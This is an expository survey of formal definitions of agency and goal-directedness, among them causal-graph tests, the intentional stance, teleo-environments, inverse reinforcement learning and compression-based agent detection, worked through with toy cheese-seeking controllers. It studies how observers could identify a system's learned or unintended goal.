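Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. By the same reasoning, a reinforcement learning process is an agent because it would produce a different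 policy in a different environment. The policy itself is generally not an agent, because it stays the same once training ends.

Kenton and colleagues don't apply this reasoning to the two controllers from the three-square example, but it can be extended to them. If the controls are reversed, so that a move succeeds with probability 0.25 instead of 0.75, the frozen "always right" controller still chooses "right", and the frozen "go to the cheese" controller still chooses the side where it detects the cheese. Neither policy has changed, so neither controller counts as an agent under the test. If the designer retrains both controllers with the controls reversed and the cheese on the right, both will learn to choose "left" when the cheese is there.

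The training process therefore passes the test, but the goal the test finds is the supplied objective. If the designer started to reward missing the cheese instead of reaching it, retraining would again reverse the controllers' choices, whichever policy the original run had produced. The test can also distinguish a designer who rewards reaching the cheese from one who rewards ending in the right-hand square. If both retrain with the cheese on the left, the first gets a controller that goes left and the second gets one that goes right. So the test separates the two objectives, which anyone could have read in the training code, but not the two policies that one objective allows.

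Moving the boundary further back doesn't help identify what the controller has learned. Suppose the designers would rewrite the reward if they learned that the cheese had spoiled. A test of the training process together with its designers would then classify the reward as a means to something else, and would come closer to identifying what the designers intended.

Tom Everitt, one of the researchers behind the definition, accepts that simple systems inherit their agency in this way. In the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, he argued that a spinal reflex reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. He contrasted these with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these ideas as half-developed.

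### Adapting without retraining

A system with frozen parameters can be a proper agent if it can learn while it runs. For example, a controller could play many rounds and record whether each move went in the direction it chose. Once most of its moves have gone the wrong way, it starts choosing the direction opposite to its target. If the controls are reversed, the chance that most of its moves have gone the wrong way is 84% after three rounds and 95% after nine.

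For such a controller, the causal test can reveal the learned goal. If the cheese stays on the left and the controls are reversed, a controller that heads for the right square will learn to choose "left", because that now usually takes it to the right, while one that heads for the cheese will learn to choose "right". Each adjusts its moves to restore its own outcome, and the supplied objective doesn't affect the adjustment because nobody has retrained the controller.

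Language models can adapt in a similar way. In their essay on agency, MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They place language models in the last group, partly because a user can teach them things in the prompt. An experimenter could therefore describe a changed consequence to a model in words, as one would to a person. If the model failed to adapt, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might have misinterpreted the description or not treated it as true.

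Even for the controller with a memory, the verdict depends on how the experimenter describes the controller. If the model contains only the current round, the rule linking what the controller sees to its move changes after the reversal, so the controller counts as adapting. If the model treats the whole history of earlier rounds as part of what the controller sees, the reversal changes that history but not the rule, so the controller does not count as adapting.

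| What the experimenter treats as the system | What changes after the reversal | Goal the test finds |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen controller without memory | Nothing | None |
| Frozen controller with memory, current round only | Its rule for moving | The learned goal |
| Frozen controller with memory, whole history as input | Only its input | None |
| Training process | The controller it produces | The supplied objective |

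MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing rules at different timescales to measure how quickly a system adapts. When it gets colder, a person puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. An experimenter who reports the speed of adaptation doesn't have to choose a single time cut-off, although the result still depends on what counts as a change in the rule.

### Which variables the model contains

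Leaving out one variable can change which goal the algorithm identifies. In the earlier example, a mouse on an icy floor can't see the cheese before it moves. Suppose an experimenter records the mouse's move and position, but not whether it gets the cheese, which is usually on the right. The mouse adapts when the ice changes. Position affects nothing else in this model, so the arrow from the ice to the policy counts as terminal, and the algorithm labels position as the utility. A mouse that wants cheese then has the same diagram as a mouse that wants to be in the right-hand square.

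According to Kenton and colleagues, if a utility is missing from the model, their algorithm labels its direct causes as utilities. If a decision is missing, the algorithm labels its direct effects as decisions. An investigator who hasn't thought of the outcome a system pursues may therefore get a definite wrong answer instead of an inconclusive one.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the rule with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a manufacturer builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. Another leaves out the blueprint and finds that the thermometer is the decision. A third leaves out correctness and finds that the designer's aim is to get a certain kind of thermometer.

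Kenton and colleagues consider each of these descriptions reasonable. The descriptions don't contradict each other, because the rule for the thermometer means something different in each model. If a model includes the blueprint, the rule describes how manufacturers turn blueprints into thermometers. If it leaves the blueprint out, the rule describes only what kind of thermometer gets made, so it also covers the designer's choice.

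A model can also miss an agent by leaving out what the agent can do. MacDermott and colleagues describe a Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass. He can still walk around his garden, so he would have some agency in a model that also included his movements.

Zachary Kenton expects that merging variables into coarser ones will usually not change whether a model contains any agents, but will affect how many there are and which variables count as decisions or utilities. He said in the online discussion that he had no results on this. If he is right, the finding that an agent is present is more robust than the finding about its goal, although the second finding matters more to someone looking for an unintended goal.

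However, not every set of variables is acceptable. Kenton and colleagues require a clear procedure for measuring and setting each variable, and they rule out variables whose values are logically linked. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents, one that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another that wants as few as possible. A graph with a separate utility node for each agent would contain two nodes related by logic instead of causation. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining utilities as functions of the variables, not as variables themselves.

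### Agency in the diagram

The modeller's choices matter even more in categorical cybernetics. Capucci and colleagues call agency "a property of the *model* of a system", meaning that a modeller can draw the same process with different controllers.

The process p·x, for example, multiplies two numbers. If a modeller draws p as a vertical wire, the diagram represents a process controlled by whatever sets p. If she draws x vertically instead, whatever sets x is the controller, and if she draws both wires horizontally, there is no controller. All three diagrams describe the same multiplication, so no experiment on it can favour one of them.

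Kenton and colleagues also rely on a modeller, but only to choose the variables and the procedures for setting them. Experiments then determine the arrows in the causal graph, and can refute the claim that a mouse with jammed steering is seeking cheese. A diagram of an optic can be tested this way only after the modeller adds a rule for how the controller chooses.

### The argument that agency is frame-dependent

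David Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make the most general version of this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. One of them, Jonathan Richens, also worked on the causal definition. They start from an account by Barandiaran and others (2009), according to which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They then argue that an observer can't check any of these conditions without making a further choice:

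1. **Boundary.** A person's stick may or may not count as part of the person, as the physicist Niels Bohr observed. Likewise, one can draw the boundary of a learning algorithm around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this can change which policy is optimal.
2. **Source of action.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to be the source of its own fall, whereas a bird does seem to be the source of its wingbeats. A causal model can express the difference, but its verdict depends on the choice of variables.
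3. **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees may have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a rock may have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, an observer needs an additional principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
4. **Adaptation.** A fixed policy adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

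They conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices on all four points. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

The controllers support the premise about adaptation. The "go to the cheese" controller changes its move when the cheese changes sides, so it adapts if changes in output count, but not if only changes in policy count. The "always right" controller doesn't adapt under either standard, so changing the frame doesn't always change the verdict.

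Even if each condition for agency depends on the frame, it doesn't follow that the verdict does. Suppose a system has a goal but doesn't adapt under one frame, and adapts but has no goal under another. It is not an agent under either. Showing that verdicts about agency vary requires cases where the combined verdict changes, such as the thermostat with and without its designers. Abel and colleagues' premises also differ in scope. The premise about the source of action is only that the choice of variables matters in some cases, while the conclusion covers every measurement.

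They call several of these choices "arbitrary", which is harder to defend. An observer who has to choose a frame may still have good reasons for preferring one. They leave open how to choose, and mention that one could pick the frame that predicts or explains most. Behavioural accounts already face similar choices. Orseau and colleagues' result depends on the observer's prior assumptions, and McGregor and colleagues allow several goals to fit the same system.

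### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. They mainly criticise attempts to read goals from a network's internal states and the predictive measure of MacDermott and colleagues.

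Some of their examples concern goals that a system can't affect. If there is no cheese in a maze, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero here. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, because every possible behaviour would get the same score. They are right, but the example shows only that the mouse's behaviour can't reveal the goal in this environment, though it might if there were cheese in the maze.

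Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Whatever goal an observer proposes, one can add a further condition and ask whether the real goal includes it. For instance, a tennis player may want just to win, or to win by a certain margin.

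An experimenter can test some of these alternatives by replacing the cheese with another food. Such tests narrow down the goal, as the test with the yellow gem did for the maze agent trained on a yellow line, but some distinctions will always remain untested. This doesn't make the tested distinctions subjective, because two experimenters who offer the same mouse the same choice of foods should get the same result, even if they describe its goal differently.

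Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in one grid, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. They argue that the calculations soon become infeasible, because methods for finding equilibria scale exponentially. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to calculate. The causal definition does not exclude such cases either, because Kenton and colleagues allow the rules in a mechanised graph to depend on each other in a cycle.

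Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal, because the same goal may have many implementations and part of it may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese although it represents only something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard tested internal measurement by training up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then training another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance.

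Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly, but their experiment gives only weak support for this. They looked for goals in the weights, which is difficult because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. The method they criticise used activations, the values that a network computes as it runs. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned. Sorting data points is also not much like pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that the limitations of their classifiers might explain the result.

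Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing systems in realistic simulations without first attributing goals to them. This avoids some assumptions but adds others, because someone has to design the simulation and choose which behaviour to record. They also concede that simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI systems. They are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

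### Right and wrong within a frame

Frame-dependence alone doesn't make goals subjective, because a verdict can depend on a frame and still be true or false once the frame is fixed. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but the train's speedometer would still be wrong if it showed 60. Similarly, once experimenters agree on the variables and how to set and measure them, they should all get the same answer about whether a policy responds to a change.

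The comparison with speed is limited because physicists can convert a speed between frames of reference, whereas no general rule converts a verdict about agency between descriptions. Causal abstraction, which Jørgensen and colleagues apply to the actor and critic, provides part of such a rule. It shows that the one-agent and two-agent descriptions are compatible, and it gives a reason, independent of taste, to reject unfaithful simplifications.

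Neither sceptical paper seems to have received a detailed published reply. Jørgensen and colleagues cite both among recent work on defining individual agents. They also show that a group can fail to be an agent if agents must always make the best response, yet qualify as one under another standard of rationality, so a frame has to specify what counts as rational as well as what to measure.

An investigator's purpose can often settle which frame to use. A developer about to deploy a frozen controller needs to predict what that controller will do, including anything it can learn from its memory, but not what a retrained one would do. For a controller without memory, this frame rules out the causal test, because nothing in the controller will adapt. The developer still needs to know whether the controller will go to the cheese, and can find out from its responses to situations it did not meet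 in training.

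## Reading beliefs and goals into behaviour

People often predict what someone will do in a new situation from what that person wants and believes. Dennett's work on the intentional stance is about when this method is justified, and several researchers have since turned parts of it into exact definitions. Applied to the controller, these definitions determine which combinations of goals and beliefs would explain its moves.

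### Dennett's stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways a chess player could predict a computer opponent's next move. From the physical stance, she would use the laws of nature to trace electrical signals through the machine. From the design stance, she would work through the program's instructions, assuming that the machine works as designed. From the intentional stance, she would assume that the computer has certain information and wants to win, and look for its best move.

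The physical stance would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculations. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, though an opponent could still anticipate many of their moves from the intentional stance. The intentional stance does not help with breakdowns, however, and predicting what an alarm clock will do when it is full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

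Dennett thinks the intentional stance must be justified by how well it predicts. He expects it to be useful if a system is probably well designed for its goals and the other stances are impractical. In *True Believers* (1981), he compares it with astrology. If birth dates reliably predicted some people's lives, we could call those people astrological systems, but there seem to be none. An intentional system, by contrast, is one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Dennett holds that any such system really has beliefs.

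The three-square controller hardly meets this standard. The rule "move to the side where the cheese appears" predicts every move of the "go to the cheese" controller, so attributing a goal to the controller does not improve the predictions.

An observer who takes the intentional stance attributes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given its experience, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese. But behaviour is evidence about a system's beliefs only if we know its desires, and vice versa. If the "always right" controller goes right when the cheese is on the left, it may want to be in the right square, or it may want cheese and believe that cheese is always on the right.

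Dennett's rules seem to favour the first explanation, because they credit a system with true beliefs about whatever it is in a position to learn. They allow false beliefs only when there is a special reason for them, but a training history in which the cheese was always on the right might be such a reason.

### An imagined environment with a success signal

McGregor and colleagues attribute beliefs and desires together, so they don't have to separate them. They start with the system's whole policy, then imagine an environment that the system might take itself to be in. This teleo-environment receives the system's actions and produces sensor readings, along with a signal at each step that indicates success or no success. The system receives the readings but not the success signal.

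A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once. If a system's policy is optimal in this sense, the theorist may say that the system acts as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed there. The teleo-environment need not resemble the system's real environment, and the same policy may be optimal for many different teleo-environments.

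Suppose that the sensor shows the cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. Whatever it shows, moving right leads to success with probability 0.75 and moving left with probability 0.25. "Always right" is optimal for this teleo-environment, which we can describe in two ways:

- The sensor is accurate, and success means ending in the right square.
- The cheese is always on the right, the sensor is useless, and success means reaching the cheese.

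Both descriptions give the same probabilities of readings and success after every sequence of actions, so they describe a single teleo-environment. The formalism therefore can't distinguish an unintended goal from an intended goal combined with a false belief. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Their framework can't distinguish the belief that a jar contains seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although a person might hold the first without the second.

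### Acting as if success has not happened yet

As a system acts and receives information, the beliefs that a theorist attributes to it should change. McGregor and colleagues find that these beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but with an unexpected extra condition.

In their example, a system succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise, it fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors can't tell the two apart. In X, action A brings a second success, while in Y, only action B brings success. The system is probably in X, which might seem to be a reason to choose A. But its goal is to succeed at least once, and the probabilities of doing so are

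- with A: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- with B: 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.

B is better because a second success is worth nothing. The system should act as if it were certain to be in Y, the only environment where its choice matters. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating beliefs value-laden filtering. It combines the system's actions and sensor readings with the assumption that success has not happened yet, even if it probably has. They prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the rest of the policy after any possible history is optimal for the environment updated in this way.

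A patient whose first treatment has probably cured her may still take a second one that helps only if the first failed. An observer who assumed that she takes only treatments she expects to need would wrongly conclude that she thinks she is still ill.

The theorist can also return to the ordinary form of Bayes' rule by changing the imagined environment so that success can happen only once. The system is then interpreted as 90% confident that it is in a version of X where nothing it does matters. The same behaviour also fits the interpretation in which the system is certain that it is in Y. Therefore, even someone who knows a system's complete policy may not be able to determine how confident the system is.

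### Every deterministic policy fits a goal

A deterministic policy always chooses the same action after the same history. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, meaning that every other policy does worse there.

The theorist can construct such an environment for a given policy by making success impossible once the system departs from that policy. For example, let every sensor reading have some chance of occurring at each step, and let the probability of success at each step be one half if the system has followed the policy exactly so far, and zero otherwise. A system that always follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. If it departs on the first step, its chance of success is 0, and if it departs on the third step, after two chances to succeed, it is 3/4. Every other policy departs from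 the given one after some possible history, so its overall chance of success is lower.

A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely optimal, because it is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random. Its probability of success is an average over those policies, so it can be optimal only if they are optimal too.

The theorem applies to a controller whose steering has jammed. This controller acts exactly as if it believed that a single move to the left would permanently ruin its chances. The same kind of belief would explain the behaviour of a thermostat or a program that prints the digits of π. Optimality for some goal therefore can't distinguish agents from other systems, even if we require the policy to be uniquely optimal.

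In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo question whether anyone could, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. Their doubt goes further than the theorem, which shows only that a behavioural test needs some prior assumption, such as a penalty on complicated goals.

McGregor and colleagues say their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, which is that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. The framework shows which attributions are permissible, but not which are better or more natural. They doubt it would ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes any other action would mean failure.

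They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, where one compares a system only with others that have similar limits on memory or computation. They have started with the absent-minded driver, a classic problem in decision theory. In a simple version, a driver needs to take the second exit from a road, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both.

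If the driver turns off with probability q at each exit, he takes the second one with probability (1 − q)q, which is highest, at 1/4, when q = 1/2. The best policy for a driver without memory is therefore random, so the link between deterministic and uniquely optimal policies no longer holds. Value-laden filtering also fails in this case. These results show that limits on a system affect which goals and beliefs fit it, but they don't yet provide a way to rank the attributions.

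### Internal states as beliefs

Looking inside the system can narrow down the attributions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows a system's internal states and how they change. They ask whether one can consistently interpret those states as beliefs about the hidden state in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which rewards depend on a state of the world that the agent can't observe directly.

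An interpretation consists of a decision problem and a map from each internal state to a probability distribution over the hidden states. It has to meet two conditions:

1. When an input changes the internal state, the corresponding belief changes as Bayes' rule requires.
2. The system's output in each internal state is an optimal action given the corresponding belief.

In Biehl and Virgo's example, the internal state of a machine is a number m between 0 and 1. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. They interpret m as the probability that the hidden state is 1 in a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978.

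Suppose m is 0, which represents certainty that the hidden state is 2. The machine outputs action 1, after which the hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The next input is 1 with probability 1/5 if the hidden state is 1, and with probability 3/5 if it is 2. If the input is 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the hidden state is 1 as

(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4.

The machine's own rule also changes m from 0 to 1/4 after this input, so the interpretation passes this check.

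Biehl and Virgo thus replace Dennett's requirement of better prediction with one of consistency. As in McGregor and colleagues' account, the beliefs don't have to be true, because a machine can reason consistently from a wrong model of the world.

This method can distinguish between some systems that behave identically. Suppose two controllers always move right. The first has one internal state for cheese on the left and another for cheese on the right, so an observer can interpret it as knowing where the cheese is and wanting to be in the right square. The observer can't interpret the second controller this way because it has only one internal state, which would have to represent certainty that the cheese is on the left after one input and on the right after the other.

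But the one-state controller still has a consistent interpretation, as a system that wants cheese and believes the cheese is on the right whatever the sensor shows. So the consistency test rules out some attributions of beliefs and goals, but it doesn't rule out attributing them to jammed steering. The test may also exclude too much, because it requires exact Bayesian updating. A trained neural network that only approximates Bayes' rule would fail.

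### Choosing environments to reveal a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers usually assume they know the agent's environment, so they have fewer unknowns than McGregor and colleagues. Even so, many reward functions typically fit the same behaviour.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two parts. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each one never changes what an agent should do. They also set aside constant reward functions, which fit any behaviour. The second part arises because the agent has not yet faced a situation where the remaining reward functions would lead to different choices. An experimenter who can design the environments can remove this part.

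In their ideal case, each state has its own reward, and the experimenter can decide where every action leads. The method has two stages:

1. The experimenter groups the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. The agent's choice reveals which state it prefers. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst.
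2. For every other state, the experimenter lets the agent either stay or take a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If this happens when the best state has a probability of 0.7, the state in question is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

One experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, each of the three searches takes about seven experiments.

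Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic experimenter, who can only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With observations from a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. They report that using a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, was effective.

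Both methods assume that the agent acts optimally in each new environment, so the agent has to know about the changes. Frozen controllers therefore pose the same difficulty here as they do for the causal test. Suppose an experimenter observes the "always right" controller with normal controls and then with reversed ones. The first observation suggests that it prefers the right square, and the second that it prefers the left. Only reward functions that value the two squares equally fit both observations, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the controller has no preference between them.

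### Wrong assumptions about the agent

Few real agents act optimally, so an observer also needs to know how much a wrong assumption about behaviour can distort the inference. Skalse and Abate (2022) examine this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for the standard models of how behaviour depends on rewards. They count an inference as successful if the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. The assumption that the agent is optimal is not robust to any error by this standard.

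Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 2, an agent choosing between actions with values of 0.75 and 0.25 picks the better one 73% of the time. An observer who assumed β = 1 would infer a difference in value of 1 instead of 0.5, but would still know which action was better. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often.

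None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions do. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 takes a reward of 1 now instead of a reward of 2 three steps later, because the later reward is worth 2 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.69 to it. An observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.9 would conclude that the later reward is at most 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37. Mistakes about actions can be worse. An observer who didn't know that a controller's left and right controls were reversed would mistake a cheese-seeker for a system that avoids cheese.

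These results apply a strict standard, under which the inferred reward function must have exactly the right optimal policies. In practice, a small error in the discount factor might do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later characterised how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen threshold.

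### What a record of behaviour leaves open

An observer who knows an agent's goal and sees it act optimally may still be unable to predict what it will do elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves bounds on such predictions. Arghal and colleagues cite the paper for limits on inferring goals, but its main results assume that the observer already knows the agent's utility and doesn't know the agent's model of the world.

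One of their examples is an AI system that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both on its current patients. It will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had naturally. Two models of the world fit all the original data but give opposite advice about the new patients:

| | Treatment 0: chance of a good outcome | Treatment 1: chance of a good outcome |
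|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit because the data contain no evidence of how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. Among the 40% who had it naturally, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage in the whole population. The other 60% could add or subtract up to 0.6. The advantage the system sees in treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

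More varied observations narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that some part of the environment will change, and not how, cannot rule out any decision.

The range also widens if the system has learned a proxy for the intended goal. Suppose an outcome that is good by the doctors' measure has at least a 90% chance of also being good by the system's measure. The advantage of treatment 1 by the system's measure could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. With no assumption relating the two measures, it could be from −1 to 1.

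An observer may learn more about a system's model of the world by studying how it pursues many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that such a model can be extracted from a sufficiently general agent's policy. A controller with one fixed task gives the observer only one goal to study. If the cheese is never on the left in training, the training record is compatible with any expectation the controller might have about what happens there, so even an observer who knew that its goal was the cheese could not rule out either move.

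## Measuring agency by compression and prediction

Since every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal, a useful test of agency has to measure what an observer gains by attributing a goal to a system. Doing so might shorten the description of what the system does or improve predictions of what it will do next, and these two benefits are mathematically almost the same.

### Goals against reflexes

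Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of predicting a system's actions. A device model assigns probabilities to the system's next action directly from its past observations and actions. An agent model predicts that the system will take the best action in each situation according to a utility function, apart from occasional errors.

The observer doesn't know which reflexes or which goal the system might have. She therefore averages the predictions of all the device models, giving more weight to those she considered more plausible beforehand, and does the same for the agent models. Such a weighted average is called a mixture. Let M_d be the probability that the device mixture gives to the recorded actions, and M_g the probability that the agent mixture gives to them. If she starts out undecided between the two, Bayes' rule gives

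P(agent | actions) = ½M_g / (½M_g + ½M_d) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

These probabilities become tiny as the record grows, so Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, L_d = −ln M_d and L_g = −ln M_g. Lower values mean better predictions, and the odds in favour of an agent are e^(L_d − L_g). A difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

The agent models need a rule for errors. A system with error rate ε takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes one of the other actions at random. The observer treats all error rates as equally likely in advance and averages over them. Suppose there are four possible actions, exactly one is best at each step, and the system takes it in k steps out of T. A given goal then assigns the record a probability of

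(1/3)^(T−k) / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from T. For a system that makes no errors in 20 steps, this is 1/21, which has a negative log likelihood of 3.0. Picking the goal out of four equally likely candidates adds ln 4, or 1.4. By comparison, guessing all 20 actions at random would cost 27.7.

### From probabilities to description lengths

An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so a model that predicts a record well also compresses it. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) uses this equivalence to measure the intelligence of whole AI systems. It also describes a standard way to choose between models that explain the same data, which is to pick the one with the smallest sum of its own length and the length of the data encoded with its help.

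Bayes' rule makes the same comparison if a model that takes ℓ bits to describe has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). Multiplying this weight by the likelihood is equivalent to adding the two lengths. A system therefore counts as an agent if it takes fewer bits to state its goal and list its errors than to state its reflexes and list the exceptions. (Negative log likelihoods based on natural logarithms are in units called nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.)

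The comparison can favour a goal-based description even when the system is entirely reactive. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game Go well without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

### Six trajectories in a gridworld

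To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contained four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture contained rules that set each move based on the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the triangle's previous move. Six kinds of cell and four possible previous moves give 24 combinations.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
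|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Taking a slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough, yet it gives stronger evidence of a goal, with odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent.

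The result for running in circles follows from how the device mixture learns. In each context, the mixture predicts a move with probability (n + 1)/(N + 4), where N is the number of earlier visits to the context and n is the number of times the triangle made that move. If the triangle always makes the same move, the predicted probabilities are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. A circle of four repeated moves would involve four contexts, each visited about six times in 25 steps. The total log loss would be about 18.1 nats, compared with 34.7 for random guessing. The agent mixture does worse than random guessing.

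For the trajectory that switches between balloons, Orseau and colleagues used an agent model whose goal can change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without goal changes, the agent model's loss rises to 92.14, which is higher than the device model's. An observer who assumes a system has one fixed goal may therefore conclude that a system with two successive goals has none.

A weakness of comparing only two hypotheses is that one can get a high probability just because the other is slightly worse. When the triangle moves at random, the comparison gives a 92% probability that it is a device, but guessing each move at random would have a loss of 138.6, lower than that of either mixture.

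The wall-following result is also less informative than it looks. Orseau and colleagues say one might be tempted to describe this triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but that the description loses its appeal once one sees the simple reflex. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, however, so the experiment compared the reflex only with a desire for balloons. (The paper's figures for this trajectory are also inconsistent. Its likelihoods differ by 25.46, while its final probabilities imply a difference of 17.24, but both strongly favour the device.)

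### What a universal prior would do

An observer with unlimited computing power wouldn't have to choose 24 contexts and four goals by hand. She could use Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which includes every computable device and gives a device whose shortest program has ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If one of these devices correctly describes the system, the weighted mixture of all devices needs at most ℓ more bits than that device to encode the record, however long the record is.

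However, agents are computable too. Some program of length c takes a goal as input, calculates the best actions and outputs them. Combining this program with an agent's goal describes the agent as a device, and adds at most c bits to the description of the goal. So M_d is at least 2^(−c) × M_g, and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1.

If c is 10, for instance, the probability that the system is an agent can't rise above 99.9%, even after a million perfect moves. The limit depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planner, c could be close to zero, and an undecided observer would hardly ever move above 50%.

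Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the universal prior with a speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. This would penalise a device that imitates an agent for the time it spends planning, but would not penalise the agent model for the same planning. But it could create the opposite problem, where everything looks like an agent, because any device can be described as an agent with the goal of behaving like that device.

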